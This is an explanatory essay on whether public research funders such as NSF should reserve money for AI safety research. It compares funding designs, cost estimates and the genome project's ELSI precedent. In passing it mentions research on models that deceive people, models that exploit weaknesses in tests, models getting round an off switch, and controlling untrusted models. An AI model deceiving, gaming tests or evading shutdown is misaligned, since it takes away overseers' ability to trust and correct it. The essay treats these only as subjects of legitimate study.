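# Whether governments should fund AI safety research as a standard part of public computer science funding

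## How public computer science funding works and what would change

Governments fund much of the computer science research at universities, mostly through grants. A public agency announces a competition, researchers submit proposals, other experts review them, and the agency funds the winning proposals over a few years. In the United States, the main agency for basic computing research outside defence is the National Science Foundation (NSF). Britain distributes most of its public research grants through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and the European Union runs a common programme called Horizon Europe.

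Some researchers argue that part of public computer science funding should always go to AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, or limit the harm they can do. This work makes up a small share of AI publications, and NSF reserves no money for it in its ordinary computing competition. Making it "a standard part" of funding could mean at least four different rules, which would apply at different stages of a grant.

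### An ordinary grant at NSF

Suppose a professor wants to build image-recognition software that learns from fewer labelled pictures. She would apply through NSF's funding call *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), or Future CoRe for short. It covers eleven programmes, from the theory of algorithms to networking, and NSF expects to spend up to $280 million a year on 400 to 600 awards. An award can reach $1 million over four years, though a typical one pays $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years. Universities, non-profit research organisations and tribal nations can apply, but companies cannot. Her project fits best under Robust Intelligence, the programme for intelligent systems in complex, realistic settings, so she would begin her proposal's title with "RI". She may appear on no more than two Future CoRe proposals in any twelve months.

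NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to write a proposal. An NSF program officer then checks that it is complete and can return it without review if it breaks the rules. Outside experts judge the remaining proposals on the two criteria that apply across NSF: intellectual merit, which is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which is the potential to benefit society. NSF's examples of broader impacts range from public scientific literacy to national security. An applicant could claim a gain in AI safety under broader impacts, but Future CoRe has no separate criterion for AI safety. In the July 2025 version of the call, NSF removed all the review criteria, award conditions and reporting duties that had been specific to Future CoRe.

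NSF has also reduced its review of proposals. Its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), in force since 8 December 2025, lowered the minimum number of reviews for most full proposals from three to two, and a member of staff can write one of them. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), the staff memo that announced the change, attributes it to a backlog left by a 43-day government shutdown and to having fewer people to clear it. The memo also lets program officers recommend an award without a panel discussion when the individual reviews support it.

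The reviewers only advise. The program officer makes the recommendation, and she may consider the whole set of projects she is funding as well as the scores. NSF lists factors she can weigh, including different approaches to a question, high-risk work that might transform a field, and "capacity building in a new and promising research area". An officer who thought AI safety was such an area could already favour it, though she doesn't have to. A division director approves or rejects the recommendation, and NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months. A separate grants office then checks the finances and issues the award, usually within another 30 days. Applicants submit 2.3 proposals on average for each award they win.

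Once the money arrives, the professor must send NSF a report every year, a final report, and a short summary of the outcomes written for the general public. If she misses one, NSF delays her later payments and any new proposals that list her.

A funding agency can steer a field by emphasizing certain topics in its calls, without reserving a fixed share of its budget for them. In August 2026, for example, NSF opened 12 new calls worth over $1.5 billion, with awards of up to five years. The calls emphasized, among other things, projects that use AI to make new kinds of science possible. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed rules that would let political appointees approve or block grants and let agencies end existing grants when agency priorities change. NSF had planned to adopt these rules but dropped the plan for now, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align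 With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

UKRI's process is broadly similar. Its engineering and physical sciences council handles most computing proposals, and applicants can usually answer reviewers' comments before a panel ranks the proposals. UKRI normally pays 80% of a project's full cost, and the university finds the rest. Horizon Europe differs more. The European Commission names topics in advance in detailed work programmes, and most collaborative projects need at least three organisations from three countries. Independent evaluators score proposals on excellence, impact and the quality of the plan. (The European Research Council, which is part of Horizon Europe, funds individual scientists on excellence alone and lets them choose the subject.) The most natural way to make safety a priority in Horizon Europe would therefore be through the work programme, whereas under Future CoRe applicants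 largely choose the subjects.

### Safety research and capability research

Any rule that favours safety research needs a way to recognise it. Safety research is usually contrasted with capability research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. The professor's image software is capability research, and so is a method for training the same model on half as many chips.

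*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists useful categories of safety research. One is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to translate the numbers inside a trained model into concepts a person can follow, so that they can see what the model has learned and how it reaches an answer. Another is "model organisms of misalignment", in which researchers deliberately create a simple example of a model that deceives people or misbehaves in some other way, then test whether the available safety techniques work on it.

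Some projects belong to both kinds of research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Researchers first developed the method as a safety technique, to get systems to do what people want, but it also made chatbots more useful as products. Delaney and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear boundary" between the two kinds of research.

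Both definitions therefore depend on what the research is "meant to" do, and two teams could run nearly the same experiment for different reasons. A funder cannot observe a team's purpose directly, so it has to rely on the proposal and the judgement of whoever reads it.

### Four designs

The first way to make safety research standard is a *reserved share*, a fixed part of a research budget that the funder may spend only on a named purpose. The funder has to choose the fraction, define what counts as safety research, sort proposals by that definition and keep accounts that show it met the target. It also has to decide in advance what to do in a year with too few good proposals. A tenth of Future CoRe would be $28 million a year, enough for 40 to 60 awards of average size. Applicants who want the reserved money must show that their projects qualify. The professor with the image software would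 not have to add anything to the proposal, and would compete for the other nine tenths.

A *dedicated programme* is a separate grant competition on one subject, with its own budget and rules. The funder writes a new call, recruits reviewers who know the subject, and finds the money from a new appropriation or elsewhere in its budget. Applicants write proposals for that call and meet any special terms. The programme's budget need not follow the agency's total spending on computing. If that spending doubles, a dedicated programme stays the same size until someone changes it, whereas a reserved share would double too. The programme can also end when its last call closes.

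A *grant condition* requires every applicant to write or do something to get funded, whatever the subject of the project. The condition could be a page on how the work might go wrong and what the team will do about it. Both the professor and a colleague who proves theorems about sorting would have to write one. The funder must tell applicants what a good answer looks like, have somebody read the answers, and decide whether a poor one can get a proposal rejected. NSF already requires applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, which reviewers look at. It can also drop conditions, as it did in the July 2025 version of Future CoRe, which no longer requires a plan for broadening participation in computing.

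The last design, *hazard review*, is a check, before or during funding, on whether a proposed project could itself cause serious harm. The main concern is dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that others could use to cause harm. An example in computing might be a tool that automatically finds security holes in software, which helps attackers as much as defenders. The funder has to define which projects need review, find people competent to judge them, and give those people the power to ask for changes or refuse the project. Applicants have to disclose the risk, wait for the decision, and perhaps change the plan or withhold some results. Most applicants would probably only have to answer a screening question.

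Only two of the designs, a reserved share and a dedicated programme, guarantee that money reaches safety research, and a dedicated programme does so only while it has a budget. With a grant condition, every applicant could write a thoughtful page about risk and the agency could still fund no safety projects. Hazard review can stop a dangerous project, but the money it frees goes to the next proposal on the list, whatever its topic. A funder could combine the designs, for instance by running a dedicated programme and putting a risk question on every application form.

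### Who pays for safety research now

Money for AI safety research comes from AI companies, philanthropists and governments. The figures for the three can't be added together because people have counted them in different units and defined safety differently.

Delaney and colleagues searched for all the relevant research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found 80 papers. They put each paper in the single category that fitted best. Of the 80, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability. One was about model organisms, and none were about safety when several AI systems interact. The count gives some idea of what the companies worked on up to two years ago, but very little of what they spent, because a paper that cost millions of dollars in computing time counts the same as one that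 cost almost nothing, and unpublished work is not counted.

Philanthropic funding is easier to measure in dollars. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest updated in 2026, gives figures for the main foundations and funds, though many of the figures are best guesses based on public statements. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's money. Its public database lists 184 grants in 2025 from its fund for advanced AI, and the digest's compiler expects its giving to more than double in 2026. The table gives dollar figures for some of the other funders.

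| Funder | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025; $177 million in the first half of 2026 | A staff member's post for 2025; for 2026, the rise in a running total on its website |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million so far; $1 billion planned for 2026 | Its own announcements; the $1 billion covers all causes, including life sciences |
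| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million in 2026 | Its own announcement |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6 million a year | Past payouts; no grant reports since early 2024 |

Summing the column could count some money twice, because Longview mostly advises other donors and the same dollar can appear under its name and theirs. The *Bulletin* warns of overlaps between its entries. Its full-year figure for Longview, about $354 million, comes from doubling the first half, and is far too high if one or two very large gifts fell in the spring. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports over $30 million in commitments to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, for 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. Adding that to the funders'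 own totals would also count much of it twice.

Still, the growth looks real. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites two older estimates. One is that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, gave about $40 million in 2019. The other, from the philosopher Toby Ord, puts all spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. The overview itself counts only work on risks from very advanced AI, such as human extinction. That definition excludes a project to stop a present-day medical AI system from failing on unusual patients, which the broader definition given above would count as safety research.

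Government funding is the hardest to estimate. The forum essay *A Genealogy of AI Safety* says it overtook philanthropy around 2023, and credits public funders including NSF, the EU, Canada, Australia and two British bodies: the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and funds safety research, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. That may have been right for 2023, but if the philanthropic figures for 2026 are roughly correct, philanthropy could have moved back ahead since.

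NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation*, a fact sheet, puts the agency's share of federal support for AI research at US universities at roughly 25%, so a rule that applied only to NSF would not cover about three quarters of that money. The fact sheet gives no figure for safety research, so US spending on it cannot simply be looked up. Its closest category is a priority area for core methods that make AI systems "more capable, reliable and widely applicable", which puts capability and safety research in the same budget line.

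## The proposal to reserve a third of public AI research money for safety

Reserving a share for safety would require NSF to divide that budget line. One well-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind current AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize in economics. They circulated a preprint in 2023 and published the final version in *Science* in May 2024.

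The money would go to two groups of problems. The first is how to build systems that are safe in the first place: checking the work of a model that can produce false but convincing answers, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding how they work inside, reducing bias, and preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory. The second is what to do when that isn't enough, including tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and defences against people who use AI for cyberattacks or mass manipulation. The list is broad enough to include both removing bias from hiring software and stopping a model from getting round its off switch. Besides ordinary grants, the co-authors suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes it to an agreed standard.

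In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a press release about the paper, co-author Gillian Hadfield said that a third "should be the minimum" for AI companies. Frank Hutter, another co-author, spoke about universities and said he wanted more public funding for trustworthy AI and more AI research overall. A reserved share can't achieve both by itself, because it only divides the budget the funder already has.

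The idea that governments should fund AI safety research predates the proposal to reserve a third of the money for it. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) urged research agencies to dedicate money to the ethical, policy and safety questions that AI raises, because researchers were mostly studying them in their own time or with private money, but they didn't specify a share. They also wanted safety work to take place inside technical projects as far as possible, since most observers thought that the separate ethics research in the Human Genome Project had changed neither policy nor the science. A funder that followed this advice could in principle reach one third without funding separate safety projects, if a third of the work inside its ordinary projects concerned safety, but that share would be hard to measure.

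Other proposals set aside shares of companies' computing power rather than public money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions two of them alongside the one-third call. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed requiring AI companies to give minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to safety research that outsiders can inspect.

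### Where the fraction comes from

Bengio and colleagues do not derive the figure of one third. They describe it as comparable to what funders spend on AI capabilities, and cite a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. The comparison does not establish the figure either. If capability research received the other two thirds of the budget, it would have twice as much as safety. The two would be equal only if another third went to something else, such as applying existing AI to medicine.

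The co-authors have better evidence that safety research was small. They estimated that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Their sources were a 2022 study of three areas of safety research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US think tank, and an online research almanac consulted in February 2024. The estimate is now dated. If safety's share of funding had matched its share of publications, raising it to a third would have multiplied it by between 11 and 33. The real increase would probably have been smaller, because the third also covers bias and ethical use, and a count of three areas of safety would miss much of that work.

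According to Gan, Anthropic more recently reported that safety work took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026. That is far below a third, though one week at one company is weak evidence about the whole field.

An obvious objection is that Bengio and colleagues could have written "a fifth" or "a half" and the rest of their argument would have read the same. To derive a share, one would have to compare what extra safety research prevents with what people give up to pay for it. Gan, an economist, does this for computing power inside a single AI company. In his model, the company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge, and that knowledge lowers the monthly chance that people permanently lose control of AI. How fast it builds up depends on safety's share of the computing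 power, *s*:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%)

The 5% starting share corresponds to a learning speed of 1. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, for instance because the company studies models already in use. The other half does need it, with diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it fivefold to 25% does so by about 62%.

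The computing power for extra safety research can come from the share used to serve customers. If that share falls from 45% of all computing power to *i*, customers lose a fraction 1 − √(*i* / 45%) of the services they would have received during the 18 months that AI takes, in Gan's scenario, to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts. In the main case, Gan lets them lose 11.5%. Safety research can then use nearly 15% of all computing power, which is about 23% of research computing power. By the same formula, safety would reach a third of research computing power if customers gave up about 25% of their services.

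This kind of calculation can produce a figure of one third, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Gan chose the 11.5% himself, and assumed the shape of the learning curve rather than measuring it. A similar calculation for public grants would need an estimate of how much risk a typical grant removes, which the one-third proposal doesn't include. A funder should probably treat the third as a starting point for negotiation.

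### The argument for public money

A third is an arbitrary fraction, but governments may still have good reason to pay for much more safety research than they do. The usual argument is that safety research is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and its producer can't easily charge them for it. Suppose a company discovers how to detect that a model is deceiving its users, and publishes the method. Its rivals can use the method for free and the public is safer, but the company has paid the whole cost, so it has less reason to do the research than society has to want it done. Brundage and Bryson used this argument in 2016, and counted ways of safely controlling advanced AI among the public goods that government should support.

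How much companies underinvest depends on the topic. Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons a company might fund safety research anyway: to protect its reputation, to comply with regulation, or to make its products more useful. Training on human feedback helps with both reputation and usefulness, so companies have plenty of reason to work on it. Delaney and colleagues expected much less growth in research on model organisms, on safety when several AI systems interact, and on "safety by design", which aims to build systems that are safe from the start, for example by proving mathematically that they will behave in certain ways. Only three of the 80 company papers that the researchers counted were on those topics.

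The public-good argument is therefore strong for some topics and weak for others. It supports finding and funding neglected topics, which a dedicated programme can do. It gives less support to reserving a fixed share of the budget, because an agency could fill a one-third quota entirely with projects that companies would have funded anyway.

Philanthropists can also fill a gap that companies leave. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers up to July 2024 on controlling untrusted models, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes. But the non-profit Redwood Research was already developing such methods with money from several philanthropic funders, and Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach by the time *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) described it. The case for public money has to be that companies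 and philanthropists together leave too much safety research undone.

Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems won't become safe on their own as they grow more capable, and that developers can't solve the open problems just by training bigger models with more computing power. The evidence they cite is mixed. Some kinds of reliability in unfamiliar situations improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. Larger models are also harder to interpret, and more capable ones are better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests people set them. This is a good reason for funders not to wait for every problem to solve itself, but it doesn't show that every problem needs more money. If Gan is right that half of safety learning happens without dedicated effort, extra funding buys less than it first appears to. Bengio and colleagues also don't know whether technical work can solve the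 hardest problems in time, and they argue for more of it partly because so few people have tried.

Research takes years, so a funder that waits for clear evidence of danger may start too late. Bengio and colleagues think that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and point out that the world took decades to confront climate change. In Gan's model, knowledge gained early is worth more because it lowers the risk in every later month. But in his scenario, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. A typical Future CoRe grant lasts three or four years, so one awarded at the start of that period would be at most half finished by the end. People who expect AI to advance very quickly therefore have reason to start funding now, but also to doubt that university grants are the best way to do it.

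The last part of the argument is that universities normally publish their results, so every company and regulator can use them. Companies sometimes keep safety research to themselves. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons: a result might help a competitor improve its products, a foreign government might exploit it, or nobody at the company may want to write it up. But publishing also has risks, because a paper on how to defend models against attack can teach attackers how to get round the defence. Mechanistic interpretability is comparatively harmless to publish, and it suits universities because much of it doesn't require the largest models. It was also one of the topics on which companies had already published the most.

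For some other topics, academics can't do useful work without access to the newest models, which belong to companies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments subsidise that access and encourage companies to let outside researchers study models before release. Without access, a university with a large safety grant would have to study older or smaller models and might miss the most important problems.

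### What a third of NSF's AI budget would buy

The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655.2 million for AI in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency's plan for 2025 had included $965.2 million. A third of the 2027 request is $218.4 million.

The table compares that third with a dedicated programme of $10 million a year. The whole US AI Safety Institute had the same annual budget in 2024, according to the University of Oxford. The grant counts assume that all the money goes to research grants of NSF's average size, which is $218,800 a year for 3.2 years in the 2027 request.

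| | Money per year | Grants running at once | New grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of NSF's AI plan for 2025 | $321.7 million | About 1,670 | About 560 |
| One third of NSF's AI request for 2027 | $218.4 million | About 1,000 | About 310 |
| A $10 million programme at 2027 grant sizes | $10 million | About 46 | About 14 |

The reserved third would be nearly 22 times the size of the small programme. Its 310 new grants would make up about 15% of all research grants NSF expects to award in 2027, across every field.

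The calculation depends on what counts as the AI research budget, which Bengio and colleagues don't define. The National Science Foundation (NSF) includes education, computing facilities and testing sites in its AI figure, and warns that the figure may overlap with other topics. The money is also spread across the agency. NSF requested only $346.3 million for its entire computing directorate, which would lose nearly two thirds of that if it had to provide the $218.4 million alone.

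Some of the AI money would already qualify. NSF lists interpretability, control and robustness among the AI topics it plans to support, though it doesn't say how much it will spend on them. If safety's share of the money were 3%, the top of the old estimate for its share of publications, about $20 million would already count and NSF would have to find another $199 million. It could also get closer to the target by relabelling work it would have funded anyway as safety research. For example, a project to make a warehouse robot more reliable could pass as robustness research without being changed.

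Congress may not accept the request. For 2026 it gave NSF $8.75 billion in total, more than twice the $3.96 billion in ordinary yearly funding that NSF requested for 2027. If it does accept, AI funding will be 32% lower than in the 2025 plan, and reserving a third for safety would leave $436.8 million for all other AI research, less than half of the 2025 AI total. NSF already expects to fund only 7% of research proposals under the 2027 request, down from 18%. A funder with a growing budget can introduce a reserved share gradually and keep other AI research at its old level, but when the budget is shrinking, the share deepens the cuts to other research.

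### Whether the field could use the money

A subject that accounted for a few per cent of AI papers may not have enough good projects for a third of the money. O'Brien and colleagues collected some evidence on this between December 2024 and March 2025. They divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 topics and invited 515 researchers to rate the topics' importance and tractability from 1 to 5. Fifty-three researchers rated at least one topic. For importance, they judged whether solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The table shows a few of the results.

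| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Ratings on each scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 and 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 and 9 |
| Finding hidden abilities in models | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 and 16 |
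| Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 | 7 and 6 |
| Controlling who can use a model, and how | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 and 4 |

All but one of the 53 experts thought that at least one topic was both important and tractable. The best-rated topics mostly involve testing and monitoring AI systems, while traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom. These ratings fit poorly with NSF's usual emphasis on basic research, though a two-year horizon was likely to lower theory's ratings. Some respondents worried about government involvement in monitoring AI agents because the same tools could be used for surveillance. They wanted funders to support monitoring outside direct government control.

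O'Brien and colleagues list 15 topics as the most promising, though two of them miss the survey's cutoff, an average of at least 4 on both scales. Giving each of the 15 an extra $10 million over two years would cost $75 million a year. That is seven and a half times the $10 million programme, but only about a third of the $218.4 million. At the same rate, the full $218.4 million would cover about 44 topics, and only 76 of the 105 received enough ratings to be ranked. The survey therefore supports spending much more than $10 million a year, but it does not show that the full $218.4 million could be spent well.

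The rest could perhaps go to topics that experts rated as important but too expensive to address with $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues think governments are especially well placed to fund these, because they can pay for large programmes over many years. But much of the work is security engineering, such as protecting the files that contain a trained model from theft. A university department that depends on graduate students and published papers may not be the best place to do it.

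A thousand grants running at once would also need close to a thousand lead researchers. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of 515 mainly from people who had written important papers on the 105 topics, and they didn't limit it to American universities. The list doesn't cover the whole field, but it suggests that NSF would have to attract many researchers from other subjects, and they couldn't all switch quickly. But five of the 31 experts who favoured research on anticipating dangerous abilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money to pay top researchers. If they are right, more funding would itself relieve part of the shortage. A funder unsure who is right could start with a few per cent and raise the share only in years when it has received enough good proposals.

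These ratings are weak evidence for any single topic. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked one. The experts chose which categories to rate and may have favoured their own subjects, and people who study AI safety have an interest in seeing it funded. Still, O'Brien and colleagues' recommendation is more specific than the one-third proposal. They ask Congress and agencies such as NSF to fund the most promising topics directly, and suggest that naming the gaps as official priorities could by itself attract other funders.

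### Whether AI companies should pay instead

Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to reduce a risk that AI companies create. Governments often make polluting factories pay for the clean-up, and AI companies can likewise profit from a system while other people bear much of the danger. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. They ask companies, as well as public funders, to reserve a third of their AI research money for safety, and they want developers of the most advanced systems to have to prove that the risks are acceptable. Such a rule would force companies to pay for a good deal of safety research, whatever public agencies did.

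Gan also examines where the extra computing power for safety should come from, although his model doesn't include taxpayers. Taking it from customers leaves them with fewer services, and taking it from capability research slows that research down. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability arrives, but it also delays the day when capability research is finished and customers can have the computing power it was using. Gan concludes that the computing power for safety should come from customers alone if they could later use most of what capability research frees up, because they would then lose more from the delay. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. The dividing line in his main case is a customer share of 63.5% after capability research ends.

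Gan gets a different answer when he uses one company's real accounts. At least 73% of that company's spending on computing power in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Because research takes such a large share, slowing capability research a little causes only a short delay, and capability research becomes the cheaper source of computing power even if customers could use everything this frees.

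In the main case, with customers paying, the extra safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. These figures aren't forecasts, because the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and the model assumes that the danger ends once AI can outperform top experts. If the assumptions are roughly right, research inside companies could reduce the risk a great deal. A public agency that funded a few hundred university projects could not replace that research.

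The model also assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and can enforce the split. Gan acknowledges that telling safety research from capability research is hard, so a company required to spend a third on safety could relabel its work, just as a public agency could. The company would also still choose the topics and decide what to publish, which are two of the main reasons for wanting public research. Making companies pay is fair, but if they also run the research, they may continue to neglect the same topics.

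Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems, should fund safety research. Companies would pay in proportion to the chips they bought, but a public agency could choose the projects and require the researchers to publish. The money would not have to come out of NSF's other AI research, although Congress would have to pass the tax and avoid spending the revenue on something else.

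## Earlier mandates to study risks: the genome project and nanotechnology

Congress has at least twice told science agencies to study the harm a new technology might do while funding its development. In 1993 it required at least 5% of the government's main budget for human genome research to be spent on studying ethical and legal questions. In 2003 it ordered research on the ethical and environmental problems that nanotechnology might cause, but let the agencies decide how much to spend. The two cases give some evidence about what a fixed percentage adds to a general instruction.

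### How the genome project came to reserve a share

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy funded it. At a press conference in October 1988, James Watson, the project's first director at NIH, announced that part of the money would go to studying the project's effects on society. According to *Adapt or perish* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014), nobody had expected the announcement.

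Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, trace the decision partly to the history of eugenics, which American states had used to justify mass sterilisation and which had inspired the Holocaust. The part of NIH that ran the project, now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), also had a more immediate worry. It expected a period in which doctors could detect a genetic disease but could not fully understand or treat it. A woman who took a test in those years might learn that she would probably develop an incurable illness. The result would not help her medically, and she could lose her job or insurance if others learned of it.

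NIH invited the first applications in March 1989. The programme became known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications", and its early topics included fairness in insurance and employment, the privacy of test results, and counselling for people with untreatable conditions. It started with 3% of NIH's genome budget and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy had no reserved share at first, but it committed 3% after Al Gore, then a senator, told one of its officials at a 1989 hearing that setting money aside would show whether anyone should take the department seriously.

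Congress wrote the share into law in 1993. The US Code requires the institute's director to make "not less than 5 percent" of the money appropriated for its main work available for research on ethical and legal issues. NIH had already reached 5% two years earlier, so the law only stopped later directors from lowering the share.

The law also covers years with too few good proposals. In the text on FindLaw, the minimum lapses for a year if the director certifies to a House and a Senate committee that not enough proposals on the ethical issues qualify. A director who wants to spend less has to tell Congress why. A reserved share for AI safety could easily include the same clause, which would partly address the worry that a funder would have to pay for weak projects to meet its quota.

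### What the genome money bought

The share has held for three decades. *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz 2014) reports that the institute's spending on ELSI grew from $1.57 million in fiscal year 1990 to $18 million in 2013. By then the institute had awarded nearly $317 million to more than 480 projects. Dolan and colleagues put the spending at $23 million in 2021, out of $437 million the institute spent on research outside its own laboratories. The share stayed between 5.1% and 5.4% from 2018 to 2021, so the institute seems to have treated the legal minimum as roughly the right amount.

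The Department of Energy's 3% was a commitment rather than a legal requirement. The department had spent $18.2 million on its own programme by the end of fiscal year 1999 and later closed it. Comparing the two agencies is the closest thing to a test of the legal minimum, since both began with the same share in the same project. The comparison is rough because the department's programme was small, with one staff member, and the department had less reason to continue once the sequencing was finished.

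The money built a research field. Dolan and colleagues say there was almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies before the programme began, apart from narrow technical assessments and some sociology. By September 1991 it had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences, and its researchers have since produced thousands of articles and books. In 2020 the institute still spent about $4 million, or 18% of the ELSI budget, on training. Other countries copied the idea, and some also set aside a fixed percentage of funding. The Dutch government earmarked 4% of a genomics budget for such research in 2001, and some Norwegian programmes allocate 2% to 5%.

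This is encouraging for anyone who worries that AI safety has too few researchers to absorb much more money. But the genome programme took more than 20 years to grow from under $2 million a year to $18 million, whereas NSF might have to find nearly $200 million of additional safety research a year for safety to reach one third of its 2027 AI request.

### Whether it changed anything

Brundage and Bryson wrote in 2016 that most observers thought the genome project's separate ethics research had changed neither policy nor the science. Later assessments are more favourable, though people close to the programme wrote most of them. Benowitz worked for the institute, and Dolan and Cho belong to a research centre that it funds.

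The best-known success that Dolan and colleagues claim for ELSI research is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which protects Americans from discrimination over their genes. They also link the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 to recommendations that an ELSI task force on insurance made in 1992. The recommendations went to Hillary Clinton's task force on health care and then into a health bill that failed. The 1996 law later barred insurers from counting genetic predictions of future disease as pre-existing conditions. ELSI findings also informed a report that became part of the evidence when the Supreme Court ruled against the gene patents of the company Myriad Genetics.

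It's hard to know how much credit the grants deserve for any of this. Many people wanted laws against genetic discrimination, and Congress might have passed them without the ELSI research. Dolan and colleagues themselves call the research only an "upstream contributor" to several of these outcomes, and they think it would be a mistake to require such programmes to prove a direct effect on policy.

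The evidence is better that the programme changed how geneticists work. Jean McEwen, who directed it, told Benowitz that this was where it had its greatest effect. ELSI researchers helped improve volunteers' consent forms and write NIH's rules for sharing genetic data. They also advised large projects on how to label populations without offending them or misleading other scientists. In these cases, findings could lead directly to changes because NIH could put new rules into its own grants. Brundage and Bryson's summary therefore seems too harsh about the programme's effect on science, and what it says about policy is largely unproven.

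### The charge that it bought commentary without influence

Some critics think the programme was designed to have little influence. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired its working group, recalled Watson telling a meeting, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Her account is second-hand and she had fallen out with NIH, so it is limited evidence. But Dolan and colleagues report that both insiders and outsiders saw the ELSI money as a political concession Watson was willing to make to get on with the sequencing.

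The working group was a committee of experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine that advised both agencies and drew up policy options. In its early years it acted much like an independent commission, with task forces on privacy and insurance. In early 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed its plan for an anthology on the genetics of behaviour. Andrews resigned, complaining that NIH was interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits. Troy Duster, the sociologist who took over temporarily, wanted to make the group independent of the genome centre. He also thought it absurd to spend 95% of the money on sequencing and 5% on studying the consequences, and suggested an equal split.

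Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside review. The reviewers concluded that the working group's responsibilities were "much too broad to be satisfied by any single body", according to NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*. They proposed moving policy work to a new committee under the health secretary and leaving a smaller group to oversee the grants. The remaining members resigned, and the working group had ended by 1997. The groups that replaced it mostly analysed the grants and suggested priorities.

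Dolan and colleagues say this could be read as NIH getting rid of an awkward critic or as a sensible division of labour. They don't choose between the two readings, but they note that few of the committees that took over the policy work were truly independent of NIH. A House committee had already seen a similar problem in 1992. It thought the programmes existed mainly to support academic research, and recommended using part of the ELSI money to pay for a separate advisory commission.

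A later evaluation, in 2000, found that the grants had paid for few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses. The evaluators suspected that the cause was NIH's standard research grant, which may not suit such work. They also found few studies of the broader social effects of genetics, and reported that some scientists remained indifferent or hostile to ELSI research. Dolan and colleagues think the institute's priorities might explain part of the gap. It wants patients to volunteer for studies and doctors to adopt genetic tests, so projects that support these goals may get funded more easily than projects that question them.

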